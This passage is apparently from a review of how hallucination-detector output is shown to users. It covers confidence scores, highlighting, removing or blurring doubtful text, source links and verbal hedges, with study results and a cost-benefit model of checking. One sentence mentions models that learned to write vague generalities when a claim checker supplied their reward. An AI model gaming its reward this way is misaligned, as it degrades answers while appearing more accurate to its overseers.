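Trust fell more on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that developers may do better to err towards low confidence. But high confidence had probably raised trust at the start, so some of the larger fall may reflect that higher starting point. Deliberately understating confidence will also lead users to check more claims needlessly and make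 them more likely to reject true ones.

The researchers assigned confidence independently of correctness, so following the score could not help anyone judge whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore tests how a display changes opinions, but not whether a real detector helps people make better decisions. Participants saw a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. They also had no decision to make, whereas someone about to take the drug might pay far more attention to a warning.

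### Highlighting doubtful text or hiding it

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) measured participants' decisions. The study used eight biographies written by ChatGPT, in which human annotators had marked every factual claim as true or false. On average, 43% of the claims were false. Each of 148 employees at the researchers' company read four of the biographies, then judged whether one statement about each biography's subject was correct. Participants could check the subject's Wikipedia page.

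The researchers showed the same biographies in five ways. They highlighted the false parts in orange, highlighted the true parts in blue, removed the false parts, made the false parts vaguer, or left the text unchanged. The vaguer version might change "before moving to Paris in 1950" to "before moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Display | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Opened the Wikipedia link |
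|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People made significantly more correct judgements when the false parts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. The difference between highlighting and the original answer was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighting made decisions worse. But people made poor use of the highlights. The same annotations determined the colours and the right answers, so participants could have got almost everything right by rejecting every orange claim and accepting the rest, but they got only 66% right.

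Some participants may have treated the colour as a substitute for checking without remembering what it indicated about a particular claim. Their group opened Wikipedia less often than the other groups, although this difference was not significant either. In an earlier study that Do and Geyer cite, users were confused that an AI would highlight its own mistakes and thought it should leave the mistakes out.

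Removal worked well here partly because people had labeled the claims. It took out all the false claims and no true ones, so participants could reject any statement they did not find in the text. A detector that caught 60% of the errors would have left about six of the fifteen false claims in an average biography. It would also have removed some true claims, which people might then have wrongly rejected. Participants' higher trust in the edited biographies was reasonable because the text contained no known errors, but with a real detector some of that trust would be misplaced.

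The researchers also corrected the vague versions by hand. The results resemble the output of models that learned to write generalities when a claim checker supplied the reward, but here only the doubtful parts became general and the model's weights did not change.

A companion paper, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, who rated different displays of the same answer. Participants most liked the display that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. It raised trust on a seven-point scale from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second.

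Trust in the system rose even though about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. This could be sensible if people were trusting the colours to identify errors rather than trusting the text. People who had thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the colours, while those who had thought it inaccurate raised theirs. Do and colleagues suggest that the colours may help users adjust their trust in the right direction. But the groups would probably have moved closer anyway, because people who give unusually high or low ratings the first time tend to give less extreme ones the second time.

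The participants could consult a source text, but they made no decisions about individual claims, so the experiments measured neither reliance nor correct decisions. The researchers simulated the detector scores. In the first experiment, they wrote them by hand. In the second, they inserted errors into a correct answer and scored each phrase by its similarity to the original, which a real detector would not have.

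The amount of detail also mattered. In the second experiment, putting a number on every word lowered ratings of how easy the answer was to check from 4.81 to 3.57. Colouring whole phrases produced a rating of 5.03, not significantly better than no colour. This is a problem for detectors that score every token, because the most precise display may be the hardest to read.

Highlights can also persuade people to accept errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that supported their answers. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make them believe wrong answers were right. These highlights marked apparent support rather than a probability of error, but a display that colours claims green when a detector rates them as safe could have the same effect whenever the detector misses a false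 claim.

### Sources, contradictions and words of doubt

A link lets the user check a claim without trusting the detector. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether each answer was correct, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links.

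Explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. Links increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Developers want both of these effects. The study did not use a detector, and worse links might not have the same effects. Both explanations and links also made people more confident in their final answers.

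Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people also relied less on these answers than on the other wrong ones. Showing users where several sampled answers disagree might help in a similar way, and would use the same information as semantic entropy. Training the model to agree with itself would also take this warning away from users.

A verbal warning can also reduce over-reliance. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people. According to Do and Geyer's summary, first-person expressions of doubt reduced over-reliance and improved people's judgements of the correct answer. The effect depended on the exact wording, so a developer can't assume that any cautious phrase will work.

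Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. If false claims are rare, rejecting even slightly more true claims can cancel out the benefit of the warning.

### Less trust without more editing

In the PaperTrail study, 26 researchers asked questions about papers and then edited text written by a language model. They did one task with PaperTrail and another with an interface that showed ordinary source citations. PaperTrail significantly lowered their trust in the model, but it did not change their confidence in the edited text or how much they relied on the model's version.

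The marks came from the working system, so this is better evidence about a real deployment-time signal than experiments with invented scores. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues used a rather crude measure of reliance: the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the edited version, adjusted for length. Rewriting accurate sentences in a different style would raise this number far more than correcting the only false date. The result therefore shows that people did not edit more, but not whether they corrected more errors.

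Participants liked the idea of seeing how claims matched evidence, but they found the interface cluttered and had limited time. The researchers conclude that people kept relying on the model's text to avoid a mentally demanding task. A false claim may still end up in the report even when the warning about it is correct and the user believes it.

Other evidence suggests that this is common. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a model designed to mix plausible false information into its answers. People who over-relied on it often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users visibly questioned or disputed the chatbot in 28.7% of relevant replies. In some of the other cases, users may have checked elsewhere, but the records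 do not show clicks or separate searches. Users were slightly more likely to check than to dispute answers that expressed uncertainty, but this may be due to the kinds of question that produce such answers.

Organising warnings better may help users act on them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark doubtful passages in long answers. The participants often struggled to decide how much text to mark, and sometimes were not sure whether they were uncertain. The researchers then built a system that groups doubtful text into a list of things to inspect, in order of priority, with some context and possible responses for each.

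The study compared U-Lens, which bases its warnings on signals from the model and evidence about each passage, with a display of simple confidence cues. The 18 participants had a limited budget for checking a long answer before passing it on. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload. Both displays included some kind of warning, so the experiment shows that organised warnings work better than simple ones, but not how much either improves on an unmarked answer. The main gain was in how people checked, which does not establish that they trusted the answer more or that the final text was correct.

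### Who benefits from a flag

The main argument for displaying a score is that users can apply their own threshold. Suppose a claim has probability p of being false, checking it takes c minutes, and using it when it is false costs L minutes of later work. Checking saves time on average if

p × L > c

or, equivalently, if p is greater than c/L. If a check takes two minutes and an error costs ten, the user should check claims with more than a 20% chance of being false. If an error costs an hour, the threshold is about 3%.

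In the previous section's invented example, 75% of the claims that the detector flagged before training were false, as were 9.5% of those it did not flag. The user with a 20% threshold should therefore check the flagged claims and skip the rest. The user with a 3% threshold should check every claim and can use the flags only to decide where to start. A user with a threshold above 75% should check nothing. A percentage for each claim would help more people than a flag, as long as it is calibrated and they understand it.

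Suppose a user has a report with 100 claims, 20 of them false. Checking each claim takes two minutes, and the user recognises every error they check. The detector flags 16 claims, 12 of them false. By checking the flagged claims, the user would find those 12 errors in 32 minutes. Checking 16 claims at random would find only about three. Checking all 100 claims would find all 20 errors but take more than three hours.

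The flags are therefore very useful to someone who would otherwise have checked a few claims or none. They could harm someone who would have checked every claim but now assumes the unmarked ones are safe, because this person finds 12 of the 20 errors instead of all of them. Users may also ignore some flags. If they check only half of them, they find about six errors, or about 30% of the total, even though the detector caught 60%.

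Real detectors can miss many more errors. Cherif divided 600 answers from small models into eight groups by one detector's confidence. In the most confident group, the average confidence was 93%, but 36% of the answers contained hallucinations. In the least confident group, the average was 57% and the hallucination rate was 73%. Displaying the raw numbers would encourage users to rely far too heavily on the answers. After recalibration, the most confident group would show 64%, which is accurate, but users would still have no group of answers they could safely leave unchecked.

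False alarms take up users' time even when users handle them correctly. In the 100-claim report, four of the 16 flags are on true claims, and checking those four takes the user eight minutes. Someone who deletes flagged claims without checking loses the four true ones. If training later makes the model more accurate, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, and users may start to ignore the flags. Warren and colleagues showed each person one conversation, and Do and Geyer showed each person four biographies, so neither experiment could measure how people respond after weeks of warnings.

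Users also differ in how much they need the display. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports that some participants ignored explanations when they felt they already knew the subject. Ignoring them saves an expert time but is dangerous for someone who is confidently mistaken, and these users can't be told apart from the detector's score.

If flagged text is hidden, the user doesn't have to act on a warning. With the same detector, hiding would remove 12 false claims and four true ones from the report, leaving eight false claims among the remaining 84. However, the user could not recover the four true claims or choose a different threshold. When Do and Geyer were designing their displays, most of the six people they consulted wanted a small mark, "[..]", wherever text was missing. A developer could make this mark open the hidden claim, its score and any evidence. Users would then see fewer errors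 by default but could still check the hidden claims if they needed them.
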